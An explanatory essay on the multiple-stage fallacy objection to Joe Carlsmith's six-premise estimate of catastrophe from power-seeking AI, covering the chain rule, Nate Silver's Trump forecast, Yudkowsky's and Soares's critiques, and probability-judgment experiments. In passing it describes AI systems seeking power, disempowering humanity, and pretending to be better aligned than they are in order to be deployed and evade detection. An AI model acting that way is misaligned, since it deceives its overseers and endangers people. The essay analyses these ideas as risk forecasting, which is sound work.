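# The multiple-stage fallacy objection to splitting the AI misalignment premise

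## The misalignment premise and the objection to dividing it

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Some researchers expect that advanced misaligned systems would try to gain power, since power helps with almost any aim, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result. There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of such an event. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly, or can list the steps that lead to it, give each step a probability and multiply. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the second method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He set out six steps and arrived at a probability of about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070.

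Critics of such estimates object to what they call the multiple-stage fallacy: listing many steps to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying to get a misleadingly low result. The objection matters most for the claim that advanced AI will be misaligned, because that claim combines several questions, which encourages forecasters to divide it further. A forecaster who splits it into three parts and multiplies their probabilities may well get a lower figure than one who judges it as a whole. Perhaps the lower figure is more accurate because the forecaster has noticed requirements that are easy to miss when giving a single estimate. The critics think the figure falls because of how the forecaster divided the question, and that it would have fallen whatever the truth about AI.

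### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), the share of A's probability in which B holds too. Rearranging that definition gives the probability that both happen, and repeating the move for a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

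The rule holds for any number of events, independent or not, as long as each factor assumes everything before it. An exact division of a step therefore cannot change the answer. If a step has a probability of 40%, the factors of its sub-steps must multiply to 40%. Two equal factors would need to be about 63% each, and three would need to be about 74%. A forecaster who gets a lower figure after dividing the step holds two conflicting opinions and cannot tell from the arithmetic which to give up.

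The main difficulty is that each step's probability must be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that three events each have a probability of 50% when considered alone. If they are independent, the probability that all three happen is 12.5%. If they instead have a common cause that settles all three together, the second and third are certain once the first has happened, so the probability is 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 50%. Multiplying the three stand-alone figures would then give a result four times too small. If the events tend to exclude one another, the product of the stand-alone figures is too high. Ignoring the conditions therefore lowers an estimate only where the steps make one another more likely, and whether the steps towards an AI catastrophe do so depends on facts about AI.

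### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties, which he abbreviates as APS. They have *advanced* capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They engage in agentic *planning*, using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also *strategically* aware, meaning that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

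The table gives Carlsmith's premises in shortened form, all with a deadline of 2070. The labels come from Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which restates the argument without the conditions linking each premise to the earlier ones. Carlsmith's probabilities depend on those conditions. For example, his 40% for disempowerment is the probability given that misaligned systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage.

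| Premise | Content, assuming the premises above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
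| Power Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with damage above $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment lower the overall probability the most, each by three fifths. Unlike the other premises, the Possibility premise concerns only when the technology arrives. Anyone who takes it as settled can divide it out, which gives 7.9% on Carlsmith's other figures.

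Carlsmith explains why he is not certain of each premise. He gives Incentives 80% mainly because collections of specialised systems, none of which plans strategically, could do most of the work people want done. He is less than certain of Power Seeking because he expects smaller failures to provide warning first, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent such large losses. He doubts Disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. He does condition his later estimates on the earlier premises, writing that once Incentives and Alignment Difficulty hold, the probability of a high-impact failure "goes up a lot", since people are then probably building systems that are dangerous and tempting to use.

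Carlsmith puts little weight on the total. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were foremost in his mind. Using his low-end figures for every premise gave a product of 0.1%, and using his high-end figures gave 40%. He gives that range in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum thread where he invited comments on the draft (a published version of the report prints the low end as about 1%, apparently a slip). If all six premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of 86% to give a product of 40%, 61% to give 5.1%, and 32% to give 0.1%. Unremarkable differences of opinion about each premise can therefore change the product by a factor of four hundred. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

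### What the misalignment premise claims

The third premise, Alignment Difficulty, is the misalignment premise. It is worded more carefully than "advanced AI will be misaligned", and compares how hard it will be to build two kinds of APS system. The first never seeks to gain or keep power in unintended ways on any input it would meet in use. The second would seek power in such ways because of problems with its objectives, but still looks attractive enough on the surface for somebody to deploy it. The premise is that the first will be much harder to build than the second.

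When Carlsmith assigns his 40%, he restates the comparison using the term "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. A practically PS-aligned system has to be safe on the inputs it will actually receive, given its capabilities and the circumstances in which people use it, but not on every conceivable input. He adds that the decision-makers may not know that a dangerous system is dangerous.

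This distinction explains much of why Carlsmith's estimate is 40% and not close to 100%. He expects *full* alignment to be very difficult, particularly with methods like those of current machine learning, where developers search for systems that score well on measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand the resulting objectives. He finds practical alignment much harder to judge. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a great deal, provided that developers keep a realistic degree of control over what the system can do afterwards. A dangerous system would also have to look attractive to deploy. One common explanation is that it would pretend to be better aligned than it is, but Carlsmith regards this as fairly specific behaviour, because the system must care about being deployed, stand to gain enough from deployment, and escape detection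 by people who are looking for exactly this. He weighs these reasons for optimism against competition between developers, the lure of profitable capabilities, and overconfidence about how well people can predict the systems they have built.

So the 40% already sums up a number of judgments, and a forecaster might reasonably want to see them separately. Here is one way of doing it, an illustration that does not appear in Carlsmith's report:

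- **A.** The system pursues goals across contexts, beyond the particular task in front of it.
- **B.** Those goals depart from what its developers intended, in a way that favours seeking power.
- **C.** The developers fail to find and correct this before deployment.

The split replaces Carlsmith's comparison of difficulties with a sequence of events, which is closer to how people usually talk about misalignment and easier to put in a chain. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 70%, B given A 60%, and C given both 50%, none of which sounds extreme. Their product is 21%, about half of Carlsmith's 40%. Replacing 40% with 21% in his chain lowers the overall figure from 5.1% to 2.7%, though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Whether 21% is a better estimate than 40% depends on how the forecaster arrived at the three probabilities.

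The 70% for A already looks doubtful. The misalignment premise concerns APS systems, which by definition plan in pursuit of objectives. A forecaster who lowers A because future AI may not be very goal-directed has probably counted that doubt once before, under Incentives, where Carlsmith put the possibility that planning systems turn out to be unnecessary. Some uncertainty about A remains, since a system could plan within one task without keeping any aim for the next. But if A should be 95% at this step, the product rises from 21% to 28.5%.

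### Six stages for Donald Trump

The objection to such chains grew out of a forecast about an American election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online wiki, recounts his argument that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to become the Republican nominee: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put the probability of a nomination at no more than 2%.

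By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chances at 75%. Arbital accepts that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people and improbable things sometimes happen. It objects instead to the claim that *if* Trump passed four stages, he would still have no better than even odds at each of the last two. If he got that far, the assumptions behind those odds were very likely wrong.

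Keeping Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages but replacing his combined 25% for the last two with the market's 75% raises the August forecast to 4.7%. That is three times the original but still a confident prediction that Trump would lose. The market price is also an imperfect measure of what Silver should have written. Traders in March knew which states Trump had won and by how much, whereas Silver in August had to average over every way Trump might have passed four stages, including ways that would have left him weaker.

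Other accounts of the miss do not mention multiplication. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Sam Wang wrote in May 2016 that he blamed analysts' biases, and thought that anyone could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver conceded that his site had "basically got the Republican race wrong". The same article quotes him, a few months after the six-stage estimate, putting Trump's chances above zero but considerably below 20%, and there he mentioned no stages. If this direct estimate was also too low, part of the error came from his view of Trump and would have affected any method he used. The case shows how a chain can go wrong at its later stages, but it is poor evidence about how often chains do worse than direct estimates.

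### Yudkowsky's three errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the earliest people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote the diagnosis that made Silver's article a standard example. Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of three errors in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and Arbital has nearly the same text.

Yudkowsky's first criticism is that forecasters condition too weakly. The probability given to each later stage should assume that all the earlier ones succeeded. He suspected that Silver had instead estimated Trump's chances of collecting delegates while still picturing him as a passing novelty. Silver certainly knew the rule, but Yudkowsky argues that knowing it is not enough, because people revise their beliefs far less when they imagine a surprising success than when they watch one happen. In the illustrative split, a forecaster estimating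 C has to picture developers whose system has already acquired aims that favour seeking power, but can easily return to picturing the developers as first imagined.

The next error is to neglect alternatives. If an outcome can happen even when one of the listed steps is false, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability of only one path, not the total. Arbital's example is Silver's sixth stage, "Endgame", which assumed a fight at the party convention. Trump collected enough delegates beforehand that no fight took place. In the wording that Kaufman quotes, Yudkowsky says that this error does not seem to have played a critical role in Silver's forecast. The arithmetic supports this, since removing the sixth stage raises the forecast only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

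The last error, the middling estimate, is a probability closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. Yudkowsky argues that people drift towards the middle of the scale, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero, even while letting the audience supply the numbers. At 50% a step, *n* steps give 1 in 2^*n*, the pattern behind a later argument by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares against Carlsmith's way of estimating. Arbital adds that the danger is greatest for readers who have studied overconfidence. The market's 75% for Trump would have broken down into something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for surviving the convention after that, and someone trained to distrust high probabilities would have hesitated to give either figure. Such readers have often heard of the conjunction fallacy too, the mistake of judging two things together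 more probable than one of them alone, and may take a long list of stages as a sign of rigour. Yudkowsky also notes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

A forecaster can correct weak conditioning or a middling estimate by changing a number already on the list, but correcting for an omitted route means adding its probability to the total and leaving the listed numbers unchanged. Yudkowsky did not recommend such corrections. He wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and called it "a doomed methodology". Kaufman, whose multi-step estimate about cryonics Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious example, grants that the method can mislead but defends its use.

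### The report's own caveats

Carlsmith knew of this exchange and cites both men. His report lists three worries about assigning conditional probabilities to a many-step argument, and they closely match the errors Yudkowsky described. People may fail to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. If people are generally reluctant to assign very high probabilities, the final probability may depend on how many premises there are. And the conclusion might be true even if some premises are false.

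He accepts the last of these outright. He writes that his figures are lower bounds even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. For instance, somebody might build the dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to build them. He would raise the 5% by "a percentage point or two" to allow for this, and calls the adjustment especially unprincipled. He keeps the six premises because they match his main uncertainties, and because learning that one of them was false would leave him much less worried, at least for the next half-century.

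Carlsmith tests the worry about the number of premises in an appendix, where he restates the argument with three premises and also gives versions phrased as reasons for expecting safety. In the short negative version, APS systems become feasible (65%), the misalignment premise holds (35%), and deployed systems then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5% as before. The 35% is lower than his earlier 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives.

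If the extra premises had been lowering Carlsmith's estimate, halving their number should have raised it. Instead, his estimate was 4.6% with three premises and 5.1% with six. The three-premise estimate should be at least as high as the other, since any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, but the difference is too small to mean anything. The test is weak, though, because Carlsmith had, by his own account, tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions and grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Someone who first met the question in its three-premise form might have answered quite differently.

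Carlsmith also counters that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide the fact that several things must all go wrong. And evidence that one way of estimating is biased does not show that another is better, since some outcomes do require many conditions.

A commenter whom Carlsmith addresses as Rob raised the objection almost immediately in the forum thread. He found it strange that anyone could study the question carefully and end up about 94% confident that no such catastrophe would occur by 2070, when to him the world looked like one in which it would. He initially guessed that the methodological source of the disagreement was the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replied that there were real questions here, but that he did not see giving up decomposition as a solution. He asked which premises Rob thought could be false in a world where the catastrophe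 still happened, and how much probability those cases deserved.

Rob had already conceded that a low estimate does not by itself prove a faulty method. He wrote that if an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, a person can think about it for as long as they like and still rightly expect that the next ball will not be magenta. But the urn's contents are known, and nobody has to estimate them one conditional probability at a time.

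## How cautious estimates shrink the product

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares turns Yudkowsky's complaint about middling estimates into a numerical prediction. He argues that if someone breaks an argument into *n* steps and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each, the estimates will be around 50% and their product will be near 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%. Three steps, as in the short version in Carlsmith's appendix, give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two (the square root of 1/64 × 1/8, which is 4.4%). Soares worries that the probabilities in Carlsmith's report are "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

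He also tested the effect on himself. His own probabilities for the three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six steps would give a lower result, then estimated them off the cuff, to the nearest 5%: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The product was 69%. He thought both results were too low.

Soares's individual estimates make the drop seem unjustified, although a small drop could be legitimate because the six premises demand slightly more than the three. He gave the incentives premise 100%, so assuming it should have changed nothing, yet he lowered the misalignment premise from 95% to 90%. He also replaced a single 95%, for misaligned systems causing a catastrophe, with two factors of 95%. Two factors of 97.5% would have kept the total about the same, but rounding to the nearest 5% rules out 97.5%. Each of these changes accounts for about half of the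 drop.

### Three premises as a minimum

Carlsmith replied that the argument has at least two separate stages however one writes it, since AI has to arrive and everyone then has to die as a result. He thought three was "pretty minimal". The three premises in his informal version are that AI arrives by 2070, that alignment is a real problem that takes some work to solve, and that humanity fails to solve it and dies. He wrote that reasonable people can doubt each premise for largely unrelated reasons, and that three premises are too few for anyone to say he had artificially added stages to lower the final probability.

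This reply rests on Carlsmith's view that claims differ in how many things they truly require. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating that probability should break it into parts and get a tiny number. On this view, a good formulation lists all of a claim's separate requirements and no others. Soares granted that some claims have many requirements, but he thought that in the case of AI, survival was the outcome that needed several things to go right.

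The reply addresses the number of steps but not the worry about overly cautious estimates, since three noncommittal estimates of 50% still multiply to 12.5%. But the short version of the argument also creates a difficulty for Soares. The kind of caution he describes lowers a high probability towards 50%, but not below it. If three steps each deserve more than 50%, caution alone cannot bring their product below 12.5%. Carlsmith's product was 4.6%, because he gave the misalignment premise 35% and the final step 20%. He judged both premises more likely to be false than true. He may be wrong, but reluctance to sound confident does not explain those estimates.

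Soares could reply that the 20% may be carried over from the six-step version, where the premises after the misalignment premise multiply to 25% (65% × 40% × 95%), since Carlsmith had tried to make the versions agree. Any excess caution about the separate steps would then already be included in the 20%. The same process might explain why 5% falls near the geometric mean. The 1-in-2^*n* rule predicts that the short version should come out eight times higher than the long one, but Carlsmith's two results were almost equal. Both could be near the middle of the predicted range because he settled on one compromise figure and fitted both versions to it, or because he believed that the answer was about 5%. The coincidence that Soares noticed does not help to choose between these explanations.

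### A quarter of the way to 50%

Suppose a cautious estimator works out the probability that the evidence supports at each step, then reports a figure a quarter of the way from there to 50%. If the evidence supports 90%, the estimator reports 80%.

The misalignment premise splits into sub-steps A, B and C. If the right probability for each sub-step is 90%, given the ones before it, the right probability for the premise is about 73%. A cautious estimator who assigns 80% to each sub-step gets about 51%.

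Dividing a step makes the loss worse. Suppose a step deserves 81%, and an estimator gives it 73% when asked about it as a whole. If the same step is split into two sub-steps that deserve 90% each, the estimator gives each one 80%, which yields 64% for the step. With enough sub-steps, the correct figures become so high that forecasters find them hard to state. A claim that deserves 90%, divided into twenty-four equal sub-steps, requires 99.6% for each, and someone who stops at a confident-sounding 95% ends up with 29% for the whole claim.

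The same habit can also make a product too high. If the right probability for each of the three sub-steps is 20%, the right probability for the premise is 0.8%. The cautious estimator moves each 20% up to 27.5% and gets 2.1%, more than twice the right answer. When *n* steps are equally probable, a pull towards 50% lowers the product if the right probability for the whole claim is above 1 in 2^*n*, and raises it if the right probability is below that. For three steps, the dividing line is 12.5%. Anyone who says that caution has made an estimate too low is therefore assuming that the right figure is fairly high, which is part of what Soares and Carlsmith disagree about. A sceptic who thinks the right probability for the misalignment premise is 1% could accept Soares's whole account of human caution and conclude that dividing the premise makes it look too likely.

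That reversal gives less protection than it seems to, because the parts of a divided claim are each more probable than the whole. If a premise deserves 40%, a cautious estimator who judges it whole will say 42.5%, which is slightly too high because the true value is below 50%. If the premise is split into three equally probable sub-steps, each deserves about 74%. The estimator gives each one 68%, and the product is 31%, which is too low.

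This rule treats high and low probabilities alike, but real forecasters may not. Someone who is uncomfortable going above 80% but willing to write 20% or 5% will err only downward. Ten steps capped at 80% cannot multiply to more than 11%, and no low estimate is raised to partly compensate. Carlsmith saw a reason to expect this bias, telling Soares that people may think it more virtuous to be sceptical and so put low probabilities on claims, whatever the claims are. If people usually do this, their estimates will be biased downward regardless of the truth.

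### Undoing the pull in Carlsmith's estimate

If Carlsmith had been the cautious estimator described above, reversing the rule on his six premises would show what he took the evidence to support. The two 65% figures would become 70%, the 80% would become 90%, and the two 40% figures would fall to about 37%. The 95% cannot be reversed this way, because an estimator who moves a quarter of the way to 50% never reports more than 87.5%. If the 95% is left unchanged, the corrected product is 5.6%, compared with the original 5.1%.

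The correction does so little because Carlsmith's chain has steps on both sides of 50%, and the changes nearly cancel.

Applying the rule forwards to Soares's probabilities gives a similar result. A forecaster who read the evidence as Soares does, but reported it with this much caution, would get 53% from three steps and 33% from six. The loss from 77% or 69% is large, and the difference between the two products shows how much the number of steps can matter. But neither product is close to 5%. For caution alone to turn Soares's reading into Carlsmith's figures, it would have to pull the numbers almost all the way to 50%, leaving them with hardly any information about AI. Soares's phrase "mostly an exercise" suggests that he suspected something like this. But Carlsmith gives specific reasons for doubting the misalignment premise, such as the chance that developers can select against visible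 power-seeking in training. A critic who finds those reasons weak disagrees with Carlsmith about alignment, and pointing to the number of steps will not settle that disagreement.

Similarly, for the illustrative forecaster whose three sub-step probabilities multiplied to 21%, reversing the quarter-way pull raises the product only to 24%. If Carlsmith's 40% is right, most of the gap between 21% and 40% must have another cause, such as the forecaster treating the sub-steps as less connected than they are.

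### Bets on seven draws in a row

A classic result in psychology points in the opposite direction to the multiple-stage fallacy. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles. One was to draw a red marble from a bag that is half red, which gives a 50% chance of winning. Another was to draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw, which gives a 48% chance. The third was to draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which gives a 52% chance. Most people chose the worse bet in both comparisons, preferring seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one in seven.

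Bar-Hillel concluded that people judge the probability of a compound event too close to the probabilities of its components. They overestimate the probability of conjunctions, in which every event has to happen, and underestimate that of disjunctions, in which one event is enough. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from an available number, such as a component's 90% probability, and adjust it too little.

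These players, however, knew the probability of each draw and had to judge the compound by feel, whereas a forecaster with a chain of premises estimates each premise's probability by feel and multiplies exactly. So Bar-Hillel's result is not evidence that products come out too high. It bears more directly on the alternative that critics of chains prefer, which is to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe as a whole. Someone who does this with a story in mind whose every step sounds likely is in the position of the player betting on seven reds, and will tend to estimate too high. Someone who thinks instead of all the separate safeguards that could fail, any one of which would be enough, will tend to estimate too low, much as people underestimate the chance that at least one of a reactor's many parts will fail.

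Another experiment gives evidence of a pull towards 50%. Psychologists took 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and asked some people to name a value for each that the truth had a 10% or a 90% chance of falling below. They then showed the median answers to other people and asked for the odds that each value was higher than the true one. If the two groups' judgments had matched, the odds would have been 9 to 1 for or against. The median reply was 3 to 1, which implies a probability of 75% rather than 90%, probably because people asked for odds start from an even chance and do not move far enough from it.

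However, neither group did well when their estimates were checked against the facts. Events that the people naming values had in effect put at 10% happened 24% of the time. Events that the people stating odds put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. The odds-givers had therefore moved about a third of the way from the right figure to 50%, more than the quarter used in the examples above. But the people who named values were overconfident by a similar amount, and moving their estimates towards 50% would have improved them. A forecaster who feels 90% sure of a step and writes 80% may therefore be making the estimate worse or better.

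Readers of Yudkowsky's post about the fallacy disagreed about this point. One saw little evidence that the error was common and worried far more about people who trust oversimplified models too much. Another replied that the method's results are themselves overconfident, since they assign extremely low probabilities. A third noted that Yudkowsky's point about middling numbers still depends on people being underconfident about the individual steps. A forecaster can be underconfident about the steps and overconfident about the result. Assigning 50% to each of six steps is cautious, but multiplying them gives 1.6%, which is a confident prediction that the outcome will not happen.

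### Fault trees and unpacked descriptions

How someone divides a question can change the answer even without a general pull towards 50%. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. One version had seven main branches, including an insufficient battery charge, a defective fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a diagram that lacked three of these branches. The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that amount. Non-mechanics made a much larger error.

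*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, a later article on the same effect published in 1994, separates several possible causes. It identifies availability as a broad threat to such estimates. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and an unlisted cause comes to mind less easily. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to can add to the error.

A fault tree lists alternative causes, whereas Carlsmith's premises must all be true together. But every chain of premises is also a list of ways for the outcome not to happen. Catastrophe does not occur if APS systems never become feasible, or if they do but nobody has a strong incentive to build them, and so on for the remaining premises. A forecaster who works through six premises has therefore considered six ways to avoid catastrophe, but nothing in the exercise prompts them to list additional ways it could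 happen.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler 1994) offers a general account of such effects. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers exactly the same cases as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people generally judge the longer description more probable. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases in this way unpacking. Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. A chain of steps towards catastrophe unpacks the alternative, so the theory predicts a lower figure for catastrophe. A list of ways AI could cause catastrophe would unpack the hypothesis itself and raise the figure. The theory thus supports the critics' claim that the form of the question matters,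 but it also predicts that a forecaster could inflate the risk by dividing the question differently.

Kaufman's estimates for cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, show the effect. He worked from a list of things that could go wrong, and concedes that his early version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons. He corrected this in a later version, though by his account Yudkowsky still regarded it as an "unpacking" trick. Tversky and Koehler found that the inconsistencies were more pronounced when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, so it may help to ask how many cases out of 100 would go a certain way. This does not fully solve the problem, since the mechanics were already answering in that form.

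### Equal shares for whatever the question lists

The experimental work closest to Soares's argument is Fox and Clemen's (2005) *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for the events a question lists. They suggest that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* builds on this by modelling the judgment as a weighted mixture of the support for an event and an equal-chances starting point. The cautious estimator's rule has the same form, with a weight of one quarter on equal chances.

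One reason the pull would be towards 50% in particular is that each step has two possible outcomes, and an equal split gives each of them 50%. Someone who knew nothing and split evenly at each of six steps would arrive at 1.6% for the catastrophe. Asked directly whether the catastrophe will happen, the same person would say 50%. Asked to divide 100% evenly among seven outcomes (the chain breaks at one of its six steps, or it runs to the end), the person would give catastrophe 14%. All three numbers come from complete ignorance, and there is no special reason to prefer any of them.

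The table gives the estimates of someone who has some knowledge but moves each estimate a quarter of the way towards equal shares. It covers the case where all six steps have the same probability, given the earlier ones.

| What the evidence supports | Answer to a direct question | Answer as one of seven outcomes | Answer by multiplying six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.6% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
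| 5% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| 77% | 70% | 61% | 36% |

Multiplying is by far the most accurate method when the outcome is improbable and the least accurate when it is probable. If 5% is right, asking directly gives an estimate more than three times too high, while the six-step product is only a little low. If Soares's 77% is right, the direct estimate is close and the product is less than half what it should be. These exact figures assume that the pull toward the middle is equally strong in every format, and it may not be. A practised forecaster who is asked directly about something very unlikely can say 0.1%. But the direct estimate is also biased, so a critic cannot use it as a neutral standard for judging the product.

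### When the product and the direct estimate disagree

The product is lower than the direct answer in every row of the table, so a forecaster who finds it lower can't tell from that which row applies. Most of the experiments have the same limitation, because they compare people's answers to differently worded questions. We would need records of actual breakdowns to know whether mechanics were more accurate with the full fault tree or the shortened one.

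Kaufman gives an example of conflicting estimates. Someone might put the probability of war at 50%, but also give 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Unless the person expects either both wars or neither, the overall probability of war must be above 50%. The person may have underestimated the risk of war in general, or overestimated it for each country once somebody had named it.

Forecasters can compare the two methods by using cases where the answer eventually becomes known. Kaufman gives the example of the conversion funnel, the series of stages between a person's first contact with a product and a purchase. Marketers routinely estimate the proportion of people who will pass each stage and multiply the estimates. He thinks the results are imperfect but "do a lot better" than guesses at the overall rate. The funnel is a favourable case for the method, because a business can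 count how many people pass each stage and correct its estimates next time. Nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe. Kaufman wanted more examples of the method succeeding or failing.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the justifications for the objection. Its author is "reasonably confident (75%)" that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, but warns against dismissing the method because it is called a "fallacy", since even very good forecasters use it by default. The author had several times seen people claim that such estimates turn out too low in practice, but had not seen good evidence for this. The post also gives little weight to the concern that the stages omit other routes to the outcome, because in most of the disputed cases the outcome does imply the listed premises with fairly high probability.

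Another, stronger claim on LessWrong is that anyone who multiplies six or more stages has at least a 90% chance of severe underestimation. The assumption is that a skilled forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next five, which multiply to an 8% chance of building a correct model. This argument is itself a six-stage product of moderate probabilities. It also leaves out the size of the errors and the possibility that an overestimate at one stage offsets an underestimate at another.

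The explanation that *Multiple stages of fallacy* accepts is that forecasters almost always underestimate how strongly the steps are connected, and so give later steps too little probability even when they try to assume the earlier ones. If that is right, a forecaster who readily wrote 95% or 99% could still arrive at a product that was much too low.

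## Estimating each step given the steps before it

The three-part split of the misalignment premise shows how far a forecaster can underestimate its probability by revising the later steps too little. Sub-step A is that the system pursues goals across contexts, B is that those goals are misaligned in a way that favours seeking power, and C is that the developers fail to correct this before deployment. Suppose that all three depend on whether alignment is hard, and that the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance it is. Each sub-step has a 95% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. The sub-steps are otherwise independent.

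Each sub-step considered alone has a probability of 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 20% = 50%. Multiplying three of these gives 12.5%.

But if A happens, that is evidence that alignment is hard. A has a 50% chance of happening, and 38 of those 50 percentage points come from the case where alignment is hard. A therefore raises the probability that alignment is hard from 40% to 38/50, or 76%. If B happens as well, that probability rises to about 94%, because the chance of both A and B is 0.40 × 0.95² + 0.60 × 0.20², or 38.5%, and 36.1 of those points come from the hard case. The table shows how this affects each sub-step.

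| What has happened so far | Probability that alignment is hard | Probability of the next sub-step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | A: 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 20% = 50% |
| A | 38 / 50 = 76% | B: 0.76 × 95% + 0.24 × 20% = 77% |
| A and B | 36.1 / 38.5 = 93.8% | C: 0.938 × 95% + 0.062 × 20% = 90% |

The correct product is 0.50 × 0.77 × 0.90, or 35%, nearly three times the 12.5%. In Carlsmith's chain, a probability of 35% for the misalignment premise would give 4.5% for the catastrophe, compared with 1.6% if the premise were given 12.5%.

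A forecaster who sees the connection but revises only half as far as the evidence warrants will write 50%, 64% and 70%, which multiply to 22%. A forecaster who revises too far, taking A as proof that alignment is hard, will write 50%, 95% and 95%, and get 45%.

An outsider cannot easily tell whether a forecaster has made either mistake. Suppose the common cause is weaker, so that each sub-step has an 80% chance if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Each sub-step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the correct conditional probabilities are now 50%, 62% and 71%, and their product is again 22%. A critic has to know what the forecaster believes about alignment before calling numbers like these too low.

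### Supposing and learning

Yudkowsky explained weak conditioning by saying that people revise their estimates less when they imagine an event than when they see it happen. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues tested this difference in *Updating* (2012). In their third experiment, 60 Princeton undergraduates in three groups answered questions about pairs of swing states in the 1992 American presidential election. One group watched the experimenter check a website to see whether Bill Clinton had won the first state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in the second. Another group only supposed the result in the first state. The third group judged the second state with no information about the first.

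The estimates averaged 64% after people learned the first result, 53% after they supposed it, and 51% with no information. Clinton had the same result in both states in 60% of the pairs. Supposing the first result therefore barely changed people's estimates, which were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect "a deficit of imagination", meaning that people could not simulate what it would be like to believe the supposed result.

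If the forecaster in the alignment example revised as little as these students did (by two points, where learning produced a revision of thirteen), the three figures would be 50%, 54% and 56%. Their product is 15%, only slightly above the 12.5% that comes from ignoring the conditions.

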